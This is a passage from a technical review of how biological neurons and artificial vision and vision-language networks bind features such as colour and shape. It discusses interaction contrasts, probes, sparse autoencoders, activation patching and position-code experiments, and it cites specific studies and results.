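The interaction contrast can be calculated for a single unit or neuron as well as for a network's output. Suppose a monkey's neuron fires 10 times a second for a bar, 10 times for a disk, 35 times for a bar joined to a disk, and not at all for a blank screen. The contrast is 35 − 10 − 10 + 0 = 15. The neuron may be responding to the pair, but a neuron that only adds evidence for bars, disks and angles could fire at the same rates, because joining the bar to the disk creates sharp angles that neither part has on its own.

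Sripati and Olson (2010), in *Responses to Compound Objects in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, argue that much of the evidence for conjunction-selective neurons has this weakness. Earlier experiments on the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the monkey's visual system, used parts that touched or nearly touched. When the parts were separated, they found that the response to the whole equaled the sum of the responses to the parts. In the example, the neuron would fire 20 times for a bar and a disk separated by a gap, and the contrast would be 0.

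However, a gap may also make the bar and the disk look like separate objects. A neuron that responds to combinations only within an object would then seem additive too.

Another approach is to show parts only within whole objects, because an isolated part has extra features where it is cut off from the rest. In *Symmetric Objects Become Special in Perception Because of Generic Computations in Neurons*, researchers built many objects from a few parts and modelled each neuron's response as a sum of contributions from the parts on the two sides. Across 180 neurons, the model's predictions correlated with the responses at 0.68 on average. This leaves about half of the variation unexplained, but interactions between the parts can account for only some of that, because neurons also respond differently each time they are shown the same picture.

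*Coding of relative size in monkey inferotemporal cortex* (Vighneshvel and Arun, 2015) used shapes with two parts, each either small or large. In some neurons, the effects of the two sizes interacted so that a shape and its enlarged copy produced similar responses. *Using compositionality to understand parts in whole objects* cites considerable evidence that a linear sum predicts responses to several objects well, but it also cites a study in which responses to familiar arrangements departed further from the sum than responses to unfamiliar ones.

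Interactions can also be negative. *Integration of head and body orientations in the macaque superior temporal sulcus* compares neurons' responses to a picture of a monkey with the sum of their responses to its head and body. The response to the whole monkey was typically smaller than the sum, and some neurons that responded to the head or the headless body did not respond to the whole monkey. One part could be suppressing the response to the other, but some neurons may instead have responded to the edge at the neck of the headless body, which the whole monkey lacks.

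The contrast depends on the scale of measurement here, as it does for logits. Suppose a neuron fires 2 times a second for a dotted box, 4 for a striped box, 6 for a dotted ball and 12 for a striped ball. The contrast is 12 − 6 − 4 + 2 = 4, but the ball's outline triples the response to either texture, so the contrast of the logarithms is zero. Neuroscientists call such a neuron multiplicatively separable. It fires twice as fast for stripes as for dots with either outline, although the effects of outline and texture do not add.

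An advantage of recording from an artificial network is that the experimenter can compute the contrast on both a unit's summed input and its output. If the input is additive but the output is not, the unit's transfer function created the interaction. If the input already shows an interaction, it must come from earlier layers.

### Similarity between objects

A network may represent a combination in the activity of many units, none of which looks selective for it. Representational similarity analysis therefore compares whole patterns of activity. The experimenter records the pattern for each object, correlates every pattern with every other, and checks whether the resulting table of correlations looks more like what a compositional code or a conjunctive code would produce.

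In the toy table below, the first number in each cell is the similarity expected from a compositional code with equally strong colour and shape components. The second is the similarity expected from a conjunctive code that gives each combination an unrelated pattern.

| | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 / 1 | 0.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
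| Red circle | 0.5 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 |
| Blue square | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0.5 / 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

Compositional and conjunctive codes differ only for objects that share one feature. For example, a red square and a red circle share half their code if it is compositional and none of it if it is conjunctive.

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* analysed Qwen2.5-VL using images that each contained one letter (L, T, H or E) in one of four colours, at one of 81 positions. For each of the 16 letter-colour combinations, the researchers averaged the activity of the patch containing the letter over the positions. They then correlated these averages with each other in every layer and averaged the resulting correlation tables across layers. The final table correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one.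 The figures were 0.83 and 0.56 for LLaVA-1.5, another vision-language model, and 0.62 and 0.46 for Gemma 3.

The overlap between the two expected patterns is enough to explain the 0.63 for Qwen2.5-VL. The full table for 16 combinations has 256 cells, of which 16 compare a combination with itself, 96 compare combinations that share one feature, and 144 compare combinations that share none. If the compositional pattern has the values 1, 0.5 and 0 for these three groups, and the conjunctive pattern has 1, 0 and 0, the two patterns correlate at 0.63.

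But the analysis could easily miss a small conjunctive component. If nine tenths of a code's variation came equally from shared colour and shape components, and one tenth from a pattern unique to each combination, the expected similarities would be 1 for pairs sharing both features, 0.45 for pairs sharing one, and 0 for pairs sharing neither. These values correlate at 0.998 with the compositional pattern, yet a later layer could still read the unique patterns if there were little noise. The result for Qwen2.5-VL shows that shared components dominate, but the model may also have conjunctive ones.

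### Colour and form in convolutional networks

In *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, Taylor and Xu (2021) gave 50 objects in 12 colours to AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the primate visual system. The colours had the same average brightness and saturation, so only hue varied. Taylor and Xu presented each object both with its texture and as a plain silhouette to check whether an effect depended on texture.

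For each object and layer, the study measured how similar the responses to the 12 colours were to each other, and called the result the object's colour space. It then compared the colour spaces of different objects. If red is close to orange and far from blue for every object, the layer's colour coding is independent of form. If red and orange are close for one object and far apart for another, colour and form interact.

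In the early layers of all five networks, colour and form were nearly independent. Their interaction increased in later layers, much more strongly in trained networks than in untrained ones. In an untrained AlexNet, two example objects had roughly similar colour spaces at both the beginning and the end of processing. In the trained version, their colour spaces were very different by the end.

Brain imaging suggests a similar progression in people. Cowell, Leger and Serences (2017), in *Feature-coding transitions to conjunction-coding with progression through human visual cortex*, showed eight people 16 objects made from four features with two values each. Two of the features were outlines and two were the fineness of the pattern inside. For each brain region, the researchers trained one classifier to identify each feature from the scans and another to identify the whole object. Their index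 is

ln(observed accuracy for objects / accuracy predicted from features)

For the prediction, an object counted as correct on a trial only if all four feature classifiers were right. If each classifier is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the predicted accuracy is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. An observed accuracy of 50 per cent would give an index of 0.20, meaning the region contains more information about whole objects than the features predict.

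Cowell and colleagues found that feature coding dominated in early visual areas, while some sites in the inferotemporal and parietal cortex had positive values on their index, meaning that conjunctive coding dominated there. A negative value doesn't rule out some conjunctive coding, because the index only measures which kind dominates. Researchers could apply the same index to the layers of a network.

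### Whether the two network studies conflict

Taylor and Xu found strong interactions between colour and form in late layers, whereas the code in Qwen2.5-VL looked compositional. The networks and images were different, but so were the measurements. The analysis of Qwen2.5-VL asks whether a red square and a red circle have similar codes. Taylor and Xu ask whether the 12 colours have the same arrangement for each object, whether or not a red square and a red circle have anything in common. The two analyses can therefore disagree about a single code:

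| Code | Similarity between objects | Colour spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Colour pattern plus shape pattern | compositional | independent |
| Colour pattern multiplied by shape pattern | conjunctive | independent |
| Unrelated pattern for each combination | conjunctive | interactive |
| Strong shared components, with distances between colours that vary by shape | compositional | interactive |

Under Taylor and Xu's method, the multiplied code looks independent because changing the shape scales all the differences between colours by the same factor. A result of "nearly independent" therefore does not show that a code is additive. Early convolutional layers work somewhat like the multiplied code, since their units register a colour only where the object is.

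The last row could describe both Qwen2.5-VL and the late layers of Taylor and Xu's networks, so the studies do not conflict. To find out whether the networks differ, someone would have to run both analyses on the same networks and images.

### Binding information

Both studies used images of single objects, which never require a network to keep track of which object has which feature. Huang and colleagues measured this ability directly in scenes with many objects. They describe a scene by a list of all possible objects, with a 1 for each object that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. If O is this list and Z is the network's representation, the binding information is

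I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the list before seeing the representation, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose every scene contains either a red square and a blue circle or a red circle and a blue square, with equal probability. Both scenes contain the same four features, so only the pairing varies, and H(O) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a probe always assigns the correct scene a probability of 0.9, the remaining uncertainty is −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, and the probe has recovered 0.85 bits.

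In most collections of scenes, the features vary too, so Huang and colleagues also report I(O; Z | F), which excludes the information about features.

Each of their test scenes contained 18 objects, made from six of eight possible colours and six of eight possible shapes. They calculated H(O) from the rules for making the scenes, which gave 39.9 bits, 7.0 of them about features. Then they trained a probe for each possible object to predict whether it was present, given the representation and the correct answers for the objects earlier in the list. The earlier answers matter because the objects are not independent. For example, once all 18 have been found, the rest must be absent. The probes' average losses on new scenes add up to an estimate of H(O | Z). No test scene's set of features had appeared in training, so the probes could not succeed by memorising scenes.

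| Part of DINOv2 and type of probe | Binding information | Beyond features |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear | 5.7 bits (14.3%) | 0.3 bits (0.8%) |
| Summary token, products of pairs | 17.9 bits (44.9%) | 12.5 bits (37.9%) |
| Summary token, deep network | 19.4 bits (48.5%) | 13.9 bits (42.4%) |
| Patch tokens, attention | 36.8 bits (92.2%) | 31.0 bits (94.1%) |

By these estimates, the summary token holds less than half of the binding information, while the patch tokens hold nearly all of it. A probe's loss can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so the first column gives minimum values, and a better probe might find more in the summary token. The values in the second column could be too high, because a poor feature probe would leave too little to subtract. This hardly matters here, since the best feature probe would change the summary token's figures by only about 0.3 bits.

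The binding information in the summary token has a fairly simple structure. Huang and colleagues built a second version of the pairwise probe in which all red objects shared one set of weights and all squares shared another. This version scored a red square by multiplying a "red" reading of the token by a "square" reading. The loss rose only from 22.0 to 24.4 bits, although the probe had a sixth as many weights. The probe could therefore recover most of the combinations without a separate set of weights for each.

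The amount of binding information also depends on the images. Lowering the camera in rendered scenes, so that objects hid more of each other, reduced the share recovered beyond features from 58.7 to 45.0 per cent. Increasing the width of CLIP's input images from 224 to 336 pixels raised its share for coloured shapes from 47.7 to 56.4 per cent. For these tests, Huang and colleagues combined the summary token with an average of the patch tokens.

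The raw pixels of an image contain all of its binding information, so a high value for patch tokens does not by itself show that the network contributed anything. The relevant measure is how easily a limited probe can extract the information. A patch that covers only a red square needs to represent red and square but not their combination, since their shared location already shows that they belong together. The attention probe almost always gave the most weight to a patch on the object in question.

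### Probes that select a location

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) tested how much depends on selecting the right patches, with SigLIP's weights frozen. Each image contained one target, a circle or an upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, among 10 to 50 distractors. Some distractors had a target colour and others a target shape, but only the target had both. The probe had to identify the target's colour and shape.

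For each test image, Michalkiewicz and colleagues made a second image by swapping the target's colour, shape or both with those of another object. This changed the correct answer but not the number of objects of each colour or shape. A probe had to get both images right, which would happen by chance 2.8 per cent of the time.

| What the probe read | Both images right |
|---|---|
| SigLIP's own summary of the image | 3.2% |
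| Average of all patch tokens | 3.5% |
| Patch tokens weighted by a learned query | 93.5% |
| Patch tokens at the target's known location | 99.3% |

All four probes were at least 99.6 per cent accurate when the target appeared alone. The failures with distractors probably occur because averaging over patches dilutes the target's signal. The target is 14 pixels wide and covers at most four of the 729 patches, so if only those patches change, the average changes by about half a per cent as much.

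The errors of the first two probes resemble those expected from additive pooling. The average-based probe's accuracy on single images rose by 28.4 percentage points when three distractors instead of one had the target's shape, and fell by 24.9 points when three had the other target shape. The probe seems to have assigned the target whichever shape was more common in the image. Neither change had much effect on the probe with the learned query.

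These results do not contradict those of Huang and colleagues, who did find binding information in a summary token. They used a different network, scenes with 18 objects, and 39,200 training scenes, compared with 6,000 here.

The learned query can also succeed without a conjunctive code in the patches. It can add separate scores for colour and shape, as the priority map does in Guided Search, which gives the target the highest total. Softmax then turns a small difference in score into a much larger difference in weight. Once the query has selected the target, the probe can read its colour and shape separately.

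The task was harder with photographs, where Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked for the colours of two objects of the same kind in one picture, such as the animal above and the animal below. Using the question to choose the patches gave both colours correctly for 17.0 per cent of pairs, compared with about 4 per cent for the two global probes and 33.0 per cent for a probe given the object's location. They attribute the best probe's low score largely to ambiguous colours and errors in the picture labels.

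### Why a readable conjunction may be unused

The main objection to all such probes is that a network can make a conjunction easy to read without using it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that makes this precise. If features are either present or absent, and only a few are present at a time, there are networks with a single layer of ReLU units in which a linear probe can read every pairwise AND to within a small error.

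Each unit in the construction receives input from a random selection of features and subtracts 1 from their sum, so it is active only when at least two of its features are present. To read "striped and round", the probe averages all the units connected to both features.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 units, and each unit is connected to a random tenth of the features. About 100 units are then connected to both stripes and roundness. If these are the only features present, each of those units outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so their average output is 1. If only one of the two is present, the average is 0. When at least one of them is present, each other feature in the image adds about 0.1 to the average, so the method works only when few features are present at once. The same 10,000 units contain a group like this for each of the 499,500 pairs of features, although few of these pairs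 may matter for the task.

The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. The layer sizes for which it holds are also impractical, since the bound for a million features includes a factor of about 25 billion. But Hänni and colleagues also showed that suitable random networks make all pairwise ANDs readable, with an error roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of units. A successful probe for "striped and round" could therefore be reading a by-product of random connections.

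This objection is strongest for linear probes of conjunctions. The pairwise probe that Huang and colleagues used also multiplies activations itself, so when a patch represents stripes and roundness in separate units, the probe can compute their AND even if nothing in the network does. A linear probe can't compute the product, but it can still detect one that later layers don't use. To show that a network uses a conjunction, researchers have to change the network's activity and observe the effect on the output, as the attention-swapping experiments in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* do for the model's attention.

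### Untrained networks as a control

A partial remedy is to repeat the measurement on a network with the same architecture but random weights. If a probe decodes a conjunction equally well from both networks, training did not produce the result. In Taylor and Xu's comparison of trained and random networks, colour and form interacted much more in the trained ones, so most of the effect must depend on what those networks had learned.

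Comparing trained and untrained networks needs care because an untrained network may also represent the separate features poorly. A probe for "striped and round" could then do worse on the untrained network because it can't detect stripes. Researchers should therefore compare how much better the probe detects the conjunction in each network than the separate features would predict. An untrained transformer would be an especially informative control for the 94 per cent that Huang and colleagues recovered from patch tokens, because different objects stay in mostly different patches even when the weights are random.

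Claims about single units need a similar control. Researchers often interpret a unit by looking for a pattern in the inputs that activate it most strongly. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), cited by Shi and colleagues, found coherent patterns about as often for random directions in a network's activity as for trained neurons. An experimenter who searches thousands of units for apparent conjunctions will find some by chance, so the selected units need testing on new images.

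Even a large difference between trained and untrained networks does not prove that the trained network uses the conjunction. Training may strengthen the colour and shape signals, which would make their product easier to decode even if the network doesn't use it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only the combinations that an experimenter thinks to test. Sparse autoencoders search for features without the experimenter specifying them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts another network's activity into a long list of components, most of which are zero for any given input. It then reconstructs the activity by adding up a fixed pattern for each active component.

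In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) argue that this additive reconstruction is badly suited to conjunctions. Their example is a language model's representation of "Starbucks". An autoencoder can give "Starbucks" its own component, which hides any relation to "star" and "coffee". It can instead activate the "star" and "coffee" components together, but it would do the same for a text that mentions a star and coffee separately. For striped balls, the choice would be between a "striped ball" component and separate components for stripes and balls.

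Their alternative adds products of two and three components to the reconstruction. With two components z₁ and z₂, leaving out the squares and the triple products, it has the form

activity ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₁z₂d₁₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the usual patterns, b is a constant, and d₁₂ is an extra pattern that appears only when both components are active. This is the vector version of the conjunctive formula ax + by + cxy.

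Across four language models, the new components improved the detection of labelled properties by about 8 per cent on average. The strength of the products was almost unrelated to how often two components were active together, with a correlation of 0.06. In ordinary autoencoders, the correlation between components' covariance and their joint frequency was 0.82. The products therefore reflect more than which features tend to occur together. However, adding them left the reconstruction error about the same, when it should have fallen noticeably if the models' activity contained large interactions that ordinary autoencoders could not describe.

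A conjunction that has no component of its own may still appear in the overlap of two components, the set of inputs that activate both. Zhang, Lin and colleagues looked for such overlaps in 36 autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma 2 (*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, 2026). No single component matched the combination "starts with a space and a capital letter", and the best match was an overlap of two. Other overlaps formed meaningful conjunctions that the researchers had not specified. For example, a component for ancient names and one for outdated words overlapped on words such as "ancient" and "fossil". But some overlaps had no apparent meaning even though the two components were active together 18 times as often as expected, so frequent joint activity is poor evidence of a conjunction.

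Zhang and colleagues also trained autoencoders on DINOv3's representations of photographs from ten classes. They scored how well a component's activity matched a class, where 1 is a perfect match. In one autoencoder, the best single component for the tench, a fish, scored 0.45, while the overlap of five components scored 0.77. Examining the components one at a time would have underestimated how well the autoencoder represented the tench.

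The design of the autoencoder also affects whether the same network activity seems to contain a dedicated detector for a category or a combination of several. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 categories, the ten photograph classes and five star ratings of written reviews. In autoencoders where each component has its own threshold, 13 of the 15 got their best score from an overlap of components. In a second design, only the most strongly activated components stay active, so each component's activity depends on the others. Across both designs, 12 of the 15 categories got their best score from a single component in the second design.

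## Changing the network to test which detectors it uses

A component that is active only for striped balls may have no effect on the classifier's output, even if its activity and the output always rise together. The texture and outline detectors are also active for those images and could produce the output without the component. An experimenter can test whether the component affects the output by changing its activity while keeping the image the same.

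### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes or silences part of a network, such as a unit, a group of units or a connection. Zero ablation sets the part's activity to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. Blocking attention between distant patches, as Doshi and colleagues did with visual anagrams, is also ablation.

Activation patching instead copies activity from one input into the run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure for language models. For images, it could go like this:

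1. Choose two images that differ in one respect, such as a striped ball and a dotted ball in the same position.
2. Run the network on the dotted ball and save the activity of one component.
3. Run the network on the striped ball, but overwrite that component's activity with the saved values.
4. Compare the logits with those from an unaltered run on the striped ball.
5. Repeat with other components.

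The choice of images limits what the test can reveal. A striped and a dotted ball have the same outline, so an outline detector's saved and original activity would be nearly identical. Patching it would change almost nothing, however much the classifier relies on outlines.

Copying a component's activity from the run on the dotted ball into the run on the striped ball tests whether the original activity was necessary for the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the striped ball's activity in that component is sufficient to produce it. A component close to the output can pass the second test only because its activity already includes the results of earlier layers.

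### Predictions for the striped ball

The table uses the three imaginary classifiers from the beginning of the report. The first gives a striped ball a response of 1, and the other two give it a logit of 3. Each classifier has a texture component, an outline component and a candidate conjunction component, which is active only when the other two components are. The candidate component adds 2.7 to the logit in the conjunctive classifier and has no effect on the output of the other two classifiers.

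| Intervention | Separate decisions (response) | Additive pooling (logit) | Conjunctive processing (logit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Striped ball** | | | |
| Silence texture | 0 | −2 | −2.9 |
| Silence outline | 0 | −1 | −2.8 |
| Silence both | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Silence candidate | 0 | 0 | −2.7 |
| **Plain box, with activity from a striped ball** | | | |
| Copy texture | +1 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Copy outline | +1 | +1 | +0.1 |
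| Copy both | +1 | +3 | +3 |
| Copy candidate | 0 | 0 | +2.7 |

The sum of the losses from silencing each component alone, minus the joint loss from silencing both, is again the interaction contrast. Under additive pooling it is 0, because the single losses add up to the joint loss. In the conjunctive classifier it is 2.7, because silencing either component also silences the conjunction, so the single losses add up to 5.7 while the joint loss is 3. With separate decisions it is −1, because silencing one detector has no effect while the other still triggers the response, but silencing both causes a loss of 1.

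Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with logic gates. If a circuit computes an AND, breaking either input breaks the output, but restoring only one input does not repair it. If it computes an OR, breaking one input has no effect, and restoring one is enough to repair the output. An experimenter who only breaks inputs, or only restores them, can therefore miss components that matter.

These predictions apply to graded scores. If the output is instead yes or no, with a cut-off of 2.5, silencing either component makes the additive classifier reject the striped ball, so both features appear necessary, as they would in an AND.

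Silencing a candidate component can distinguish between networks that produce identical outputs. The two networks described earlier both compute (x + y)², one by squaring a sum and the other by adding x², y² and 2xy from separate units. In the second network, silencing the unit for 2xy lowers the striped ball's score from 4 to 2 and leaves the striped box and the plain ball at 1. The first network has no such unit, and silencing the one that squares the sum reduces all three scores to 0. Single-feature images are therefore an essential control, because if silencing a candidate also lowers the striped box's score, the component may only be passing on a sum.

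Path patching is a more selective method that lets a change reach only one later component. In the conjunctive classifier, silencing the texture component lowers performance by 2.9 points. Its direct connection to the output accounts for 0.2 points of that drop, and its connection to the conjunction component accounts for the other 2.7. Ordinary patching of the texture component gives only the total.

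### Compensation and unnatural states

Real networks may not match the table exactly. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads in language models, which contribute little until another part fails and then replace some of its effect. In one study, the backup restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect. If a backup did the same for the texture component of the additive classifier, silencing that component would lower the logit by 0.6 instead of 2.

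Compensation can also make a network that adds its evidence look like one that makes separate decisions. If the outline component became more active whenever the texture component was silent, and vice versa, each single ablation would have little effect and the double ablation a large one, which is the pattern expected from separate decisions.

Ablation can also put a network into a state that no image would cause. Suppose the texture component is 1 for stripes and −1 for dots. Setting it to zero, or to its average over equal numbers of both, gives a value that later layers may never have received during training. The output could then change because the state is unusual rather than because texture evidence is missing. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites this as a reason to copy activity from a real input instead. Copying is usually better,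 but it doesn't remove the problem. If the component is copied from a dotted image into a run on a striped one, it will indicate dots while the rest of the network may still carry traces of stripes.

### Double dissociation

Psychologists used a similar argument long before anyone could edit a neural network. Suppose a patient with a brain injury can recognise textures but not outlines. Outlines might just be harder to recognise, so any injury would affect that ability first. A second patient who can recognise outlines but not textures makes that explanation unlikely. This pair of cases is called a double dissociation, and researchers often take it as evidence that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

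The inference is weaker than it looks, because a double dissociation can occur without any part dedicated to either task. Imagine two units that both contribute to both tasks, where a task fails if its total is below 2.5:

| Units left | Texture task | Outline task |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 + 1 = 4, succeeds | 1 + 3 = 4, succeeds |
| Second only | 1, fails | 3, succeeds |
| First only | 3, succeeds | 1, fails |

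Someone who saw only the successes and failures would infer that one unit detects texture and another detects outline. In a network, the experimenter can also read the totals and see that each ablation lowered both of them.

Even if a network has separate texture and outline components, silencing them one at a time does not show whether it adds or multiplies their outputs. In both the conjunctive and the additive classifier, silencing the texture component would impair the recognition of textures and spare outlines, and silencing the outline component would do the opposite. This double dissociation tests whether the two features have separate detectors, not how the network later combines the detectors' outputs.

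### The car detector

Sometimes researchers can see how a network combines features by reading its weights. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for InceptionV1, a convolutional network also known as GoogLeNet. One unit in its later middle layers responds to cars by combining the outputs of earlier detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights also depend on position, so windows increase the unit's activation near the top of its receptive field, and wheels near the bottom.

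The unit is sensitive to the arrangement of parts, but its weights alone do not make it a conjunction detector. If windows and wheels each add 1 to its input and the unit subtracts 1, the ReLU unit responds only when both are present. If it subtracts nothing, wheels alone activate it, and its response to both parts is the sum of its responses to each. Measuring its response to windows alone, wheels alone, both and neither would show whether it detects the conjunction.

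Other units in InceptionV1 detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate paths that inhibit each other, and later units respond to either. Olah and colleagues point out that the network could instead have learned to respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

Ablation results are harder to interpret in the layer after the car detector. There, the network spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs, instead of giving cars their own unit again. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Another unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Silencing such a unit affects the scores for several kinds of image, so a drop in the score for cars doesn't mean that the unit's function is to detect cars.

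Olah and colleagues tested their account of the network's curve detectors by setting weights by hand, which reproduced much of the original behaviour. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) returned to these detectors in *Curve Circuits*. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* automates the search for the relevant connections. Its algorithm starts at the output, patches the incoming connections, keeps those that matter and works backwards from them. Patching is especially useful for transformers because their weights alone do not determine which tokens exchange information.

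### Position codes in vision-language models

Patching has produced detailed evidence about binding in vision-language models. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) studied Qwen2-VL, and the final version (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) covers seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families. Each model was given several coloured shapes and a sentence describing all but one, and had to describe the remaining one.

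The researchers conclude that the models do this in three steps, using position codes. These are patterns of activity that represent an object's place in the image, whatever its colour or shape. The model finds the position codes of the objects already mentioned, selects the code of the missing object, and uses that code to retrieve the object's features. A different set of attention heads carries out each step. Attention heads are attention operations that run side by side in a layer, each with its own weights.

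To identify the heads for the second step, the researchers used pairs of images showing the same two objects with their positions swapped. Suppose the first image has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the second has them reversed. The sentence mentions the red square, so the right answer is "blue" for both. The researchers copied a head's output at the last word from the second run into the first. If the head carries the missing object's features, the answer should stay "blue", because the missing object is a blue circle in both images. If the head carries the missing object's position, the copied output means "left". The red square is on the left in the first image, so the model should answer "red".

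Copying the outputs of some heads shifted the logits towards "red". In Qwen2-VL, these heads were mainly in layers 18 and 19. To find the heads for the third step, the researchers changed the missing object's features but kept its position. Copying the outputs of these heads shifted the answer to the new features. Most of them were in layers 20 to 27.

The researchers also edited the codes directly. In realistic computer-generated pictures of two animals, they subtracted the average code for one position and added the code for the other. This redirected the answer more than 79 per cent of the time in every model and for each of the three kinds of head. These are the best results from the many edit strengths and numbers of heads they tried.

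In the 2025 version, researchers asked Qwen2-VL for the colour of a named shape among four objects. Attention uses part of each image patch's activity, called its key, to determine how much weight the patch gets. The researchers swapped the position codes in the keys of two objects' patches. When they did this in layers 21 to 28, the model reported the other object's colour 93 to 99 per cent of the time. The edit exchanged only the codes that determine where the model gets the colour, not the colours. This is strong evidence that these models can bind a colour to a shape through a shared location, without a separate detector for every pair. That fits the mostly compositional code found in Qwen2.5-VL, although the models might also have some conjunction detectors.

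The models make more binding errors when objects share colours and shapes, and their position codes were also less distinct in those scenes. To test whether the weaker codes caused the errors, the researchers took average codes from scenes with distinct objects and patched them into scenes with shared features.

| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, patched codes |
|---|---|---|---|
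| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% |

The patch recovered between 11 and 50 per cent of the lost accuracy. Weak position codes seem to explain some of the errors, but in three of the four models most of the loss remained. The patched code also gives the model the missing object's position, so it could help even if the original mistake was in working out which object the sentence had left out.

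The same heads matter for counting. In Qwen2.5-VL 32B, silencing the 250 highest-scoring of 2,560 heads reduced counting accuracy to zero, while silencing the 500 lowest-scoring heads left it near 70 per cent. The number of silenced heads therefore does not explain the drop. But the high-scoring heads may also be needed for other tasks, such as producing a coherent list, which the counting prompt required.

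All these experiments examined how a language model uses image tokens. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* reports a three-stage mechanism inside a vision transformer trained to take language as an additional input, so this kind of binding may also occur outside the language model.

### Search heads and training to point

If objects with shared features interfere with each other, handling them one at a time should help. Molmo, a vision-language model, learned to "point", or write the coordinates of each object before answering. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* examines whether the model also attends to the objects one by one as it writes. In the model's middle layers, attention was concentrated near the object whose coordinates it was writing, and the match was closest in layer 19.

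To test whether attention determined the coordinates, the researchers replaced the attention map for one object with the map for another. The model became more likely to write the second object's coordinates, and this effect also peaked in layer 19. They call the heads responsible for this effect "search heads".

When the researchers swapped in the attention map of a later object in the sequence, the model continued from there and skipped the objects in between. When they swapped in the map of an earlier object, the model returned to that object but then resumed where it had left off, without recounting the objects in between. The model therefore seems to keep some record of which objects it has counted, separate from where it is currently attending.

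Qwen2.5-VL has search heads too. Preventing a few of them from attending to the image substantially lowered its accuracy, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads did not. However, a version of Qwen2.5-VL that had learned to point to objects in random order was resistant to attention swaps. A network may therefore solve the task in more than one way, and a swap may affect two models differently even if they have the same architecture.

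The researchers then tested the effect of pointing by training two versions of Qwen2.5-VL. One answered search questions directly, and the other first listed each object's coordinates, shape and colour. The training scenes had 50 objects and at most one target. Both versions were almost perfect on new scenes with a single target, even though the tests used combinations of colour and shape that had not served as targets in training. When the scenes contained more targets, which should make the search easier, only the pointing version stayed accurate. For a counting task, the researchers trained the models on scenes with up to 10 objects. On scenes with 11 to 15, the direct version's accuracy fell to zero for the larger numbers, while the pointing version continued to do well.

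The researchers conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors. The search results are less direct evidence for this than a count of swapped features would be. The scenes with extra targets all contained a target, so a model that tended to answer "yes" would also have scored well on them. The pointing version also received more detailed training, since its examples gave the colour and shape of every object it listed. A control experiment on counting partly addresses this concern. Models that located each object before describing it did best. Models that wrote dots in place of coordinates, or gave the coordinates after the description, did worse.

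A change to the image can have a similar effect without any training. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, drew three horizontal lines across each picture and told the models to scan it section by section. GPT-4o's average search score on flat scenes, which combines accuracy on images with and without a target, rose from 0.48 to 0.73. Instructions without the lines were not enough. These results come from models of 2024 and 2025, and we can't tell from them which internal mechanism the lines affected.

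### What hard-negative fine-tuning changes

Training changes many weights at once, so an improvement does not show which component caused it. Training can also have unexpected effects. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing to Generalize* that vision-language models can outperform the language models they were built from on text-only tasks.

One popular way to improve binding is to train a model on hard negatives, which are wrong answers that differ from the right one in a single detail, such as "left of" instead of "right of". Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The training questions were about spatial relations, colours, counts, and relations such as who is wearing what, and each had one right answer and two hard negatives. The table shows accuracy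 on new questions of the same kinds and on spatial questions from CV-Bench, an independent test with two options per question.

| Model | Same kinds of question, before → after | CV-Bench spatial questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.5% → 51.1% | 57.6% → 60.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 53.0% → 59.8% | 62.8% → 85.9% |
| Idefics2 | 52.2% → 52.6% | 63.8% → 69.8% |

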